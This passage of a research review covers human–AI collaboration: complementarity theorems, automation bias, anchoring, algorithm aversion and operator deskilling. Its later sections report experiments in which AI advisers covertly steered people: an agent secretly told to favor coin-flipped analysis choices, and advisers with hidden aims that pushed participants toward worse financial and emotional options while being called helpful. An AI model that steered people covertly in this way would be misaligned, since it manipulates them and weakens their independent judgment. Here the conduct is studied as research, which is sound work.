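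Donahue and colleagues turn this into a general condition. If the AI is better on average, the pair beats it when

(person's average error − AI's average error) × average weight on the person < covariance

The covariance measures how strongly the weight on the person rises in the kinds of case where the person has the advantage. In the example, the left side is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 in both versions. The covariance is 0.1 with similar strengths and 0.175 with distinct ones, so the pair with distinct strengths beats its better member by 0.05 grades.

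It follows that a pair can't beat its better member if that member is at least as good as the other on every kind of case. The pair also can't do so if the person gives the AI the same weight everywhere, because the covariance is then zero. A pair can still beat its better member when both find the same cases difficult. In a version of the example from Donahue and colleagues, both do worse on the first kind of record, but the pair again reaches 0.45 because the doctors' disadvantage is much larger there than elsewhere.

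The model also implies that a pair that beats both members must do worse than the person alone on at least one kind of case. When the two members have distinct strengths, the doctors' error on the second kind of record rises from 0.35 to 0.46. If most records of that kind came from one group of patients, that group would be worse off.

### No fixed rule is safe everywhere

A pair that settles disagreements by confidence can be less accurate than either member alone. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* for yes-or-no questions on which each member gives a calibrated probability. Calibrated means that among all cases where a member estimates 70%, the answer is yes in 70%. Unless it essentially always follows the same member, any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into one answer, such as averaging them or following the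 surer member, will in some situations be right less often than the less accurate member.

In an invented example, averaging two calibrated estimates does worse than either member alone. A doctor and an AI each estimate the probability of infection for 50 patients, of whom 40 are infected. The doctor recognises 35 of the infected patients with certainty but can't tell the other 5 from the 10 healthy ones, and so estimates 33% for those 15. The AI recognises those 5 with certainty but can't tell the 35 from the healthy ones, and so estimates 78% for those 45. For the ten healthy patients, the two estimates average 56%, so a rule that diagnoses infection when the average is above 50% is wrong about all ten. For another 50 patients, the doctor and the AI swap roles. Over all 100, the doctor and the AI are each right 85 times alone, but the averaging rule is right only 80 times. Following whichever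 member is more certain also gives 80.

Someone who had kept records of both members' estimates could get all 100 right, because the combination of 33% and 78% occurs only in healthy patients. Calibration describes how reliable each member is separately, but settling a disagreement requires knowing how reliable each one is given the other's answer. Peng and colleagues' rule lacks this information and has to work in every possible situation. Their theorem shows that averaging can fail even when both members are calibrated, but not that it will fail in a particular hospital. The theorem concerns the share of yes-or-no answers that are right. If the measure is squared error, averaging the probabilities never does worse than the less accurate member.

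The theorem's one exception is a rule that normally follows one member but switches to the other when the other is completely certain. The switch is safe because a calibrated member is never wrong when completely certain; being 95% sure is not enough. In practice, this suggests letting one member decide and the other overrule only obvious mistakes.

The theorem does not apply to a person who looks at the case itself, because the decision then depends on more than the two probabilities. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example from 1954, a formula predicts that a man will make his usual trip to the cinema, but an observer who knows that he has just broken his leg can confidently overrule it. Such knowledge lets a person reject the AI's answer mainly when it is wrong, as Campagner and colleagues' condition requires.

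Records of past answers can help too, but they don't always show whose answer to trust. Shi and colleagues fitted rules to past human and AI answers and confidence ratings, then used them to choose between the two on new questions. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pairing, the pairs averaged 0.3 points below their better member, even when the researchers picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results. The confidence ratings were only moderately good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues had more success with images. On the most distorted images, combining the answers alone gave 63.6% accuracy, and adding both sides' confidence and their typical mistakes for each category raised it to 74.8%.

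### Double counting and unknown quality

A person may also fail to notice that the AI's advice rests on evidence they have already used. Suppose a doctor starts from even odds that a patient has a disease. A laboratory test favors the disease by 3 to 1, and the doctor's own examination points against it by 4 to 1. The odds are then 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. An AI that has only the laboratory result correctly reports 75%. If the doctor treats this as new evidence, the test counts twice and the odds become 9 to 4. The doctor's estimate rises to 69%, although the evidence still supports only 43%.

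Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model people who always double count in this way. If the human's and the AI's information overlaps little, the pair does best until the AI becomes so good that it does better alone. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person perform worse, a better one helps the pair do better than either alone, and a very good one does better alone. With high overlap, the pair never does best. These are results about a model, and people who learn to allow for the overlap would do better.

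Often nobody yet knows how good the AI is at the task, for instance when a scientist asks a new language model to predict the outcome of an experiment. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when someone in that position can be sure of improving on their own forecasts, which is augmentation and not yet synergy. If the errors are uncorrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, it is enough to know that the AI's forecasts have at least some minimum relation to the truth. The person can then give them a small weight and be sure to gain on average. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, a guaranteed gain requires

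γ < δ × s

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two members' errors, δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth, and s is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is error. For an expert with s = 0.2, δ would have to be more than five times γ for us to be sure that the AI will help. It is harder to be sure of this for better forecasters.

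Byun and Wilder compared human and language-model forecasts of real events and of social-science results, and found that the humans' and models' errors were positively correlated. Telling the models to focus on factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

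## Why do people accept wrong recommendations?

People can adopt an automated system's mistakes in two ways. In an error of commission, someone acts on wrong advice, as when a doctor prescribes the wrong drug because a program recommended it. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software left unmarked. Automation bias can lead to both, because a person with this bias doesn't check the system's warnings or look for problems where it gives none.

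In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on both kinds of error, which Skitka's NASA report *Automation* also describes. Eighty students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Of the 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong instructions on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

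| Events | Right without the aid | Right with the aid | Aid's own record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct instruction | 71.9 | 83.0 | 88 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 5.8 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | about 6 | 2.1 | 0 |
| All 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 | 88 |

The aid missed six events. Students using it overlooked 41% of them, compared with 3% for students without it. They also obeyed 65% of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them obeyed all six. The aid still raised the average score by five points, which is augmentation, but the students barely beat the aid's own score of 88. If they had been as watchful as the unaided group when the aid failed, they would have got about 95 events right.

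Professional pilots made errors of commission too. According to the trade magazine Aviation Today (2000), experimenters reminded pilots before a simulated flight that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When the warning system falsely reported a fire, nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. Afterwards, they wrote in a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough evidence of a fire.

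Errors of omission do not always come from too much trust. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that "over-reliance" can misdescribe these errors, because they have several causes and training does not address all of them. A radiologist who knows that the software misses tumours might still examine the marked areas first and run short of time for the rest.

Researchers have explained that people accept wrong recommendations (errors of commission) because doing so saves effort, because seeing an answer sways their own judgment, or because they reasonably trust a system that is usually right. It is rarely possible to tell from a single wrong decision which of these caused it.

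### Saving effort

Accepting a recommendation takes far less work than checking it. Skitka and her colleagues also suspected social loafing, the tendency to try less hard when sharing a task, in this case with a computer. Their questionnaires give this some support. The more students felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map, the more errors they made (the correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors). However, they answered after the flights, so some may have been explaining their behavior in hindsight. Students with the aid also reported as much effort as the others and were no better at their main task, keeping the target centered, so if the aid saved them effort, they didn't notice it or use it on that task.

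People can save much more effort with an AI agent. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes 20 professionals who thought aloud while using an agent to complete a company's data science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and so finished less of the test. Participants chose how much to delegate, so the weaker analysts may have delegated most and might have made mistakes even if they had delegated less.

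### Anchoring on an answer already seen

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or answer one sees. In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that even an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it. To measure how far advice moves someone, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

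Suppose a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in a tissue sample are cancerous, then sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30%. The weight given to the AI's advice is 0.5, because the pathologist moved halfway toward its estimate. A weight of 0 would mean that the pathologist ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean that they adopted it.

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues had 28 pathology experts make such estimates for 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images again, this time with the AI's estimate visible. In each round, half the images had a time limit of ten seconds each. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a type of DNA test.

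In 38 of the 560 aided estimates, or 7%, an expert who had been right at first followed the AI to a wrong answer. In 29 others, an expert who had been wrong followed it to a right one, so the advice led to a net increase of nine wrong answers. Yet the estimates' average distance from the true percentage fell, from 13.6 to 11.7 points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it. The same advice could therefore make the estimates more accurate on average while leading to more wrong decisions about the DNA test.

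The 7% is a share of all aided estimates, including many in which the expert had been wrong at first or the AI was right. When the expert was right and the AI wrong, experts must have given in more than 7% of the time. But no group repeated the task without the AI. Experts probably don't give the same estimate twice, so some of the 38 estimates may have changed for other reasons. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent (there were 19 in each condition), but the wrong estimates were further from the truth under time pressure (27.8 points against 19.4).

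Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) analysed the same data further in *Stuck on Suggestions* and found that the AI's figure influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate. Its influence was greater under time pressure. They take this as confirmation of anchoring bias, but a weight of about 0.5 is also reasonable for independent advice that is as good as one's own judgment. They also note that people on average move only about 30% of the way towards advice, so the pathologists may have made better use of it than most people do.

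Varying when people see the advice is a better test of anchoring. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored three points higher than those who saw it later. If this small difference reflects anchoring, then anchoring helped the clinicians, because the AI was better than they were.

### Trust in a system that is usually right

Even someone who reasons perfectly will sometimes accept wrong advice. Suppose a doctor is right on 75% of yes-or-no questions and an AI on 90%, and their errors are uncorrelated. In 1,000 cases they disagree 300 times, and the AI is right in 225 of these disagreements. If the doctor can't tell when the AI is right, the best policy is to follow it every time. The doctor then gives up 75 right answers for wrong ones. A researcher might attribute all 75 to automation bias, although any other policy would have led to more errors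 in total.

It can also be reasonable not to check. Checking is worthwhile when

chance that the advice is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × cost of the mistake > cost of the check

In the flight simulation, 6 of the aid's 94 instructions were wrong, so a student had to check about 16 instructions to find one error. That effort would be worthwhile in a real cockpit, but students taking part for course credit had less at stake.

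Still, trust does not explain all of their errors. On average, the students thought that only 82% of the aid's instructions were right, when 94% were. Someone who expects almost one instruction in five to be wrong has good reason to check a gauge that is never wrong. Trust did play some part, since students who thought more of the aid's instructions were wrong tended to make fewer errors of commission (a correlation of −0.44). Skitka's text describes the opposite relationship, but that does not match how the report labels the figures.

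Trust that was once reasonable can also lead to errors later, if a system becomes less reliable and its users do not notice.

### Wrong advice from a machine or from anyone

Knowing about these risks does not reliably protect people. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or conventional sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

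Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given the flawed set averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians given the flawed set also put the right diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it was about 28 points on each. Many physicians still resisted the errors. On the same assumption, they put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the altered cases. The 14-point loss is also a poor guide to the harm in practice, because a model would rarely be wrong in half of all cases. If it were wrong in 5%, a loss of 28 points on each would lower the overall average by 1.4 points, before counting any benefit from correct advice.

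In a reply, the diagnosis researchers Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu argue that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source. A wrong diagnosis in a referral letter might mislead a doctor just as much. The trial can't rule this out, because all the physicians knew that their recommendations came from an AI. It would have needed another group that received identical wrong recommendations, presented as the opinion of an experienced colleague. If that group did better than the one with AI advice, the difference would be due to automation.

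A group that got no advice would show how much of the loss is harm from wrong advice. Suppose doctors score 85% on a case with right advice, 70% with none and 57% with wrong advice. Of the 28 points between right and wrong advice, only 13 are harm from the wrong advice, and the other 15 are help the doctors did not get. Skitka's experiment included an unaided group, but not one with a human assistant. A human co-pilot who called out the events and made the same 12 mistakes might have misled the students just as often.

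*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared how doctors responded to advice labelled as coming from an AI or from an experienced radiologist. The participants, 138 radiologists and 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine, each received eight chest X-rays with suggested diagnoses, six right and two wrong. Human experts had prepared all the suggestions, including those labelled as coming from an AI.

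Both groups of doctors were much less accurate when the suggestion was wrong, and the label made no significant difference. Among the radiologists, 28% gave a wrong diagnosis both times they received a wrong suggestion, and another 28% were right both times. Among the other doctors, 42% were wrong both times and 17% right both times.

Radiologists rated suggestions as worse when they thought an AI had made them, but wrong suggestions misled them just as much as when they thought a human had. Doctors' opinions of AI advice may therefore be a poor guide to whether they will follow it. In a 2023 follow-up that used only correct advice, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, doctors instead rated advice labelled as AI higher than advice labelled as human.

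These results support Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. Gaube and colleagues suggest that a diagnosis, whatever its source, may anchor doctors and lead them to look for features that confirm it. But their experiment is from 2021, and doctors who have since become used to capable language models may now trust a machine more than a colleague.

In practice, AI advice could mislead doctors more often than a colleague's advice, even if they are equally ready to believe both, because they may see it earlier. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors typically ask a colleague after looking at a case themselves, whereas software may show its answer before they have formed a view.

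It is also unclear who is most at risk. In the pathology study, experts with more professional experience relied less on the AI. But Gaube and colleagues found that no personal characteristic they measured, including years of experience, significantly predicted which doctors within each group would be misled by wrong advice.

### Decisions without a known right answer

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew which answer was right, but experts also make many choices for which the evidence supports more than one answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts still make the important decisions when an agent does the work. Anthropic tested this assumption in a randomised trial with its coding agent, Claude Code. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports the results.

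Fifty specialists in causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, spent about an hour analysing data for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to recommend whether it should extend an advisory service to all its farms or discontinue it. The service needed to raise productivity by about 3% to 4% to be worthwhile. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists five decisions that each analyst faced, each with two defensible options.

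| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Compare adjusted levels | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
| Farms to assess | All members | Only farms enrolled in the service |
| Weighting | By production | Every farm equally |
| Recommendation | Discontinue | Extend to all farms |

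For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. An instruction hidden from the analysts told the agent to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

On the first four decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

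Many analysts probably had no opinion to give up. According to a German account, KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a side in 77% of the decisions. In 39%, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. But when analysts had taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

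KIberblick compares this to anchoring, but the agent also gave arguments, all for one option. Herdağdelen and colleagues do not claim to know whether the analysts were persuaded or merely went along.

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to make a recommendation if the agent favored it, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.069). The agent also did not make them significantly more likely to recommend something that conflicted with their own estimate.

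However, the estimate depended on the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on those choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An agent can therefore influence a conclusion considerably without arguing for it.

The analysts rarely acknowledged this influence. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Turner, a data scientist, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. Still, the analysts may have known where the arguments came from. People explaining a choice of method would normally give the reason for it, not say who or what suggested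 it.

The agent also made the analyses better and faster. According to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (iFeng), 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The agent also cut the median time from 90 minutes to 65. An organisation that banned the agent to keep its analysts independent could expect slower work with more mistakes.

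The 86% figure might be lower in ordinary work. The researchers told the agent to take sides, and they used a single task with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to the subject, and almost a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. But an agent without such instructions also favors some options. In a separate test, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

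The trial measured the agent's influence on the four analytical choices, meaning whether an analyst would have chosen differently if the agent had favored the other option. Following the agent was not over-reliance, because neither option was wrong. An analyst without a strong view who took the agent's suggestion lost no measurable accuracy.

Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a September 2026 experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues. They designed everyday financial and emotional decisions with one best option each, so they could tell when an AI adviser's influence led to an error. The 233 participants rated the options before and after talking to an adviser. Advisers with a hidden aim of promoting a worse option multiplied the odds that participants would prefer it by about five to eight. Even so, more than three quarters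 of the participants called these advisers helpful.

When no option is known to be better, whether deferring to the agent does harm depends on why an organisation wanted a person's judgment. The cooperative's board may only want a competent analysis, which the agent helped to provide. But if the board asks two analysts so that each can check the other, their agreement may mean little. Two analysts who made the four choices by coin flip would agree on all of them one time in 16. If both used an agent with the same preferences and each followed it 86% of the time, they would agree on all four about one time in three.

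## Why do people overrule right recommendations?

People benefit little from an accurate AI if they reject its advice. This error, called under-reliance, does the most harm when the AI is better at the task than the person, and it is the main reason doctors did worse than the AI in four of the seven clinical studies described earlier.

Accurate advice can change very little, as a recent study of heart scans shows. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (2026), Playford, Brescacin and colleagues had five cardiologists at an Arkansas hospital read 200 echocardiograms (ultrasound scans of the heart). Half the patients had severe aortic stenosis, a dangerous narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Each cardiologist read every scan twice, once with and once without an AI program's assessment, with four weeks between the two rounds.

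| | Cardiologists alone | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases found | 79.4% | 83.8% | 100% |
| High-gradient cases | 94.0% | 97.4% | 100% |
| Low-gradient cases | 66.4% | 71.7% | 100% |

Low-gradient cases are easy to miss because the pressure difference across the valve is below the usual threshold for severe disease, even though the valve opening is very small. The AI found all of them. It also flagged 18 of the 50 patients with moderate stenosis, but none of the 50 with mild or no stenosis. With its help, the cardiologists found only about a fifth of the severe cases they would otherwise have missed, and even this gain could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 9.2 percentage points).

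Playford and colleagues blame entrenched habits. They point to one cardiologist who did no better with the AI, and report that the other four improved significantly on the study's main measure of accuracy. But leaving out the least improved of five people after seeing the results usually makes the group's improvement look larger. Echo IQ, which makes the program, sponsored the study and employs or pays three of the researchers, so the researchers had no obvious reason to understate the benefit.

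The cardiologists may have had better reasons for resisting the AI's advice than the table shows. The AI applies the same guideline cut-offs that the researchers used to define severe stenosis, so its perfect score is less impressive. Some low-gradient cases are also hard to confirm without further tests. The cardiologists got better at choosing whom to refer for further investigation when they had the AI's help, so some of them may have treated its warning as a reason to investigate rather than as a diagnosis.

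### Losing trust after seeing a mistake

People may also reject an AI's advice because they have seen it fail. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied why people often choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm in *Algorithm Aversion*. In their first experiment, 361 participants acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how past students had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

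Three groups first went through 15 practice cases. One group saw how accurate their own predictions were, another saw how accurate the model's were, and the third saw both. A control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students. Each prediction within five percentiles of the truth earned a dollar.

In all five experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, a model made better predictions than people did. Yet participants who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it over their own than those who hadn't, even if they had just seen it outperform them. The same happened when they chose between the model and another participant, so pride in one's own work can't fully explain it. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who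 makes the same mistake.

People who had expected the model to be nearly perfect could reasonably lose some confidence in it. But those who saw both sets of predictions had also learned that their own were worse, which should have mattered more to their choice.

These experiments don't show that people distrust algorithms in general. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, for example when forecasting how popular songs would be. The preference weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered.

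The two sets of findings are compatible because people can prefer an algorithm's judgment to another person's and still prefer their own to both. Logg and colleagues note that researchers often cite an influential paper, evidently the one by Dietvorst and colleagues, as if it were about how often people use algorithms, when it is about how people respond to seeing an algorithm err.

A newer experiment also found no general aversion to AI advice. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's work with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which answers were correct, so teachers could work out that the student deserved an 8 in one version and a 2 in the other. They told some teachers that the suggested grade came from a colleague, and others that it came from an AI.

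When the suggested grade was too harsh, the teachers' own grades missed the fair one by an average of 1.38 points if the suggestion supposedly came from a colleague and 1.58 points if it supposedly came from an AI. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). When the suggested grade was too generous, its supposed source made no significant difference. Teachers therefore overruled the AI no more readily than a colleague, and less readily when the suggested grade was too harsh.

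Every suggestion in the experiment was wrong, so the results can't show how often teachers would overrule a right one. The reason for the difference is also unclear, because Goulas et al. argue that teachers saw the harsh AI as competent but also report that teachers rated its ability below the colleague's.

People can lose trust in an AI that has made no mistakes. At work they often don't learn whether they or the AI was right, so they may judge the AI by how often it agrees with them. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) models people who always keep their own answer when they feel confident. When unsure, they follow the AI at the same rate as it agrees with them in the cases where they feel confident.

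Suppose such a person is wrong on 20% of the yes-or-no questions they feel confident about. A perfect AI would contradict them on exactly those questions. They would then follow the AI on only 80% of the questions where they are unsure, even though it is always right. The researchers tested this model in simulations based partly on data about real people's accuracy and confidence. They did not test it on people using an AI.

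### How radiologists misjudged the AI's evidence

People who have nothing against an AI may still misjudge how much its advice is worth. The most detailed evidence comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2023). In this study, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. They estimated the probability of each abnormality and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up.

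The radiologists saw some X-rays with no other information and others with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI, a 2019 program called CheXpert, used only the X-ray. The researchers took the average judgment of five experienced chest radiologists as the right answer, so "accuracy" here means agreement with those experts, who could be wrong.

By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

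The average included both gains and losses. The AI's predictions helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and when the radiologist had been unsure. They did harm when the AI was unsure, and when the radiologist had been confident that the abnormality was absent. More evidence can't, on average, harm the performance of someone who combines it correctly, so the radiologists must have been using the predictions wrongly.

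To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues used data from 68 radiologists who had judged the same patients with and without the AI. They estimated how much weight these radiologists gave to each source:

final odds = (radiologist's own odds)^0.88 × (strength of the AI's evidence)^0.26

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction is when the abnormality is present than when it is absent. A radiologist who correctly combines the AI's evidence with their own gives both an exponent of 1 and counts only what the AI's evidence adds to their own.

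Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI then makes a prediction that is nine times as likely if the abnormality is present as if it is absent, and its evidence is independent of the radiologist's. The odds should rise to 9 to 4, a probability of 69%. With the estimated weights, the probability rises only to 34%, so the radiologist still thinks the abnormality is unlikely and overrules the AI.

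Open distrust doesn't explain why the radiologists gave the AI's output little weight. They had studied 50 examples of it beforehand, and in a survey afterwards only 16% considered it inaccurate.

Giving the AI too little weight would lose some of its benefit, but it would not make radiologists less accurate, because their estimates would still move in the right direction. They did worse because they treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, when it was based on the same X-ray they had read. This double counting, described earlier, can push an estimate the wrong way.

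For example, suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 40% chance of one, while the AI, based on the same shadow, reports 30%. The radiologist should probably lower the estimate slightly. But 30% is well above the usual 10%, so a radiologist who treats it as new evidence raises the estimate instead, from 40% to about 50% with the estimated weights.

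Agarwal and colleagues compared this explanation with two others in which radiologists allowed for the overlap. The model with double counting fitted the data far better. When the AI reported a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, although correct reasoning would have lowered them. Only the model with double counting reproduced this pattern.

The researchers then sorted the cases by how much the AI's evidence would mislead someone who ignored the overlap. Error here is the distance in percentage points between the radiologist's estimate and the panel's answer.

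| AI's evidence, if treated as independent | Share of cases | Change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Points the right way and is not overstated | 25.1% | −9.5 points |
| Points the right way but is overstated | 52.4% | +3.2 points |
| Points the wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 points |

Weighted by their shares, the gains and losses almost exactly cancel, so accuracy did not change on average. Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent. This counts against another explanation the researchers considered, that radiologists only revise upwards, perhaps because they fear liability for a missed disease.

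### Too much confidence in oneself

People can also overrule good advice because they overrate their own judgment. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found this in a 2024 experiment with 1,501 members of the American public. Each participant judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates and told participants so.

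Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as GPT-4o alone (73.3%). They did better than GPT-4o when it was unsure, but when it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it. They were also overconfident, since 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false were true.

In a follow-up experiment, participants judged some statements without GPT-4o's estimates, which let the researchers separate the effects of two mistakes. Correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the low weight they gave the AI would have raised it by only 0.1 points.

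In a formula like the one for the radiologists, the fact-checkers gave their own information an exponent of 1.6 and the AI's an exponent of 0.8. Both groups favored their own view, but the radiologists did so mainly by discounting the AI, and the fact-checkers by exaggerating what they knew. The researchers suggest that professionals understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice. This is only a guess, because the two groups also did very different tasks.

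As AI improves, people lose more accuracy by favoring their own view. The researchers estimated how people would do with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, if they responded to its probabilities as participants had responded to GPT-4o's. With web access, the model alone was right 86.4% of the time, while people who saw its probabilities would be right only 83.0% of the time. The loss would be smaller if people have learned to trust AI more since the GPT-4o experiment.

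### The broken leg

Overruling an AI is sometimes right. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts whether a man will go to the cinema, but it has no information about his broken leg. With a broken leg, he almost certainly won't go.

Most facts that people know and an AI doesn't are less decisive. A cloudy area on a chest X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely, while the absence of one makes cancer more likely. The AI in the radiology experiment had no access to such facts. Knowing them helped the radiologists, but only by the 4% reported above.

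People may overrule an AI's answer for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In the grading experiment, one teacher asked how to grade a child who would be married off at 12 if held back a year. A teacher might raise that child's grade out of concern for her future, even if the AI had scored her answers correctly.

Overruling a yes-or-no prediction improves accuracy only if the special fact makes the prediction more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 such predictions, and in 20 of the cases a "broken leg" makes it wrong. A person spots all 20, but also sees an exception in 100 ordinary cases, where the formula is right 90% of the time. If the person overrules it in all 120 cases, they correct 30 errors and create 90. Overruling would improve accuracy only if the person mistook fewer than 25 of the 980 ordinary cases for exceptions.

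People can easily make more mistakes than that. Almost every case has an unusual detail, and people can usually think of a reason why it might matter. The formula may already reflect that detail through other information, in which case the person counts it twice. People may also remember the times they were right to overrule a formula but never find out about many of the times they were wrong.

Dietvorst and colleagues collected explanations for algorithm aversion from earlier writers. One is that people believe algorithms can't properly consider individuals. The record of human forecasts suggests that people overestimate the advantage humans have in judging individual cases. Meehl reviewed 20 studies in 1954 and found that algorithms outperformed people. A review of 136 studies in 2000 found algorithms about 10% more accurate than people on average. If individual details often made the algorithm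 wrong, and experts could reliably recognise those cases, the experts should have done better.

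## Do reviewers notice when a usually reliable system fails?

If people usually lose accuracy when they overrule a good algorithm, an organisation might tell its staff to follow the algorithm and step in only when it fails. The staff then have to notice the failure, which can be harder than making the decision themselves. They would have to look at the evidence to decide a case, but when they monitor a system they already have its answer. If they stop looking at the evidence, nothing seems to change until the system goes wrong.

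### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate what they can, and the operator must watch the automatic controls and take over when they fail. But the routine work the machine now does also gave the operator practice for the difficult moments.

An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around its target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has only monitored the process for a long time may control it like a beginner when taking over. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, when they need more skill than usual. Their knowledge of the plant fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge also reported a worry that automated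 plants relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

Operators also need to know what the process is doing right now. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over in an emergency can't do that. Researchers call the combined loss of skill and awareness the out-of-the-loop performance problem.

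Operators may be unable even to check an automatic system's work. A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the most spending on operator training.

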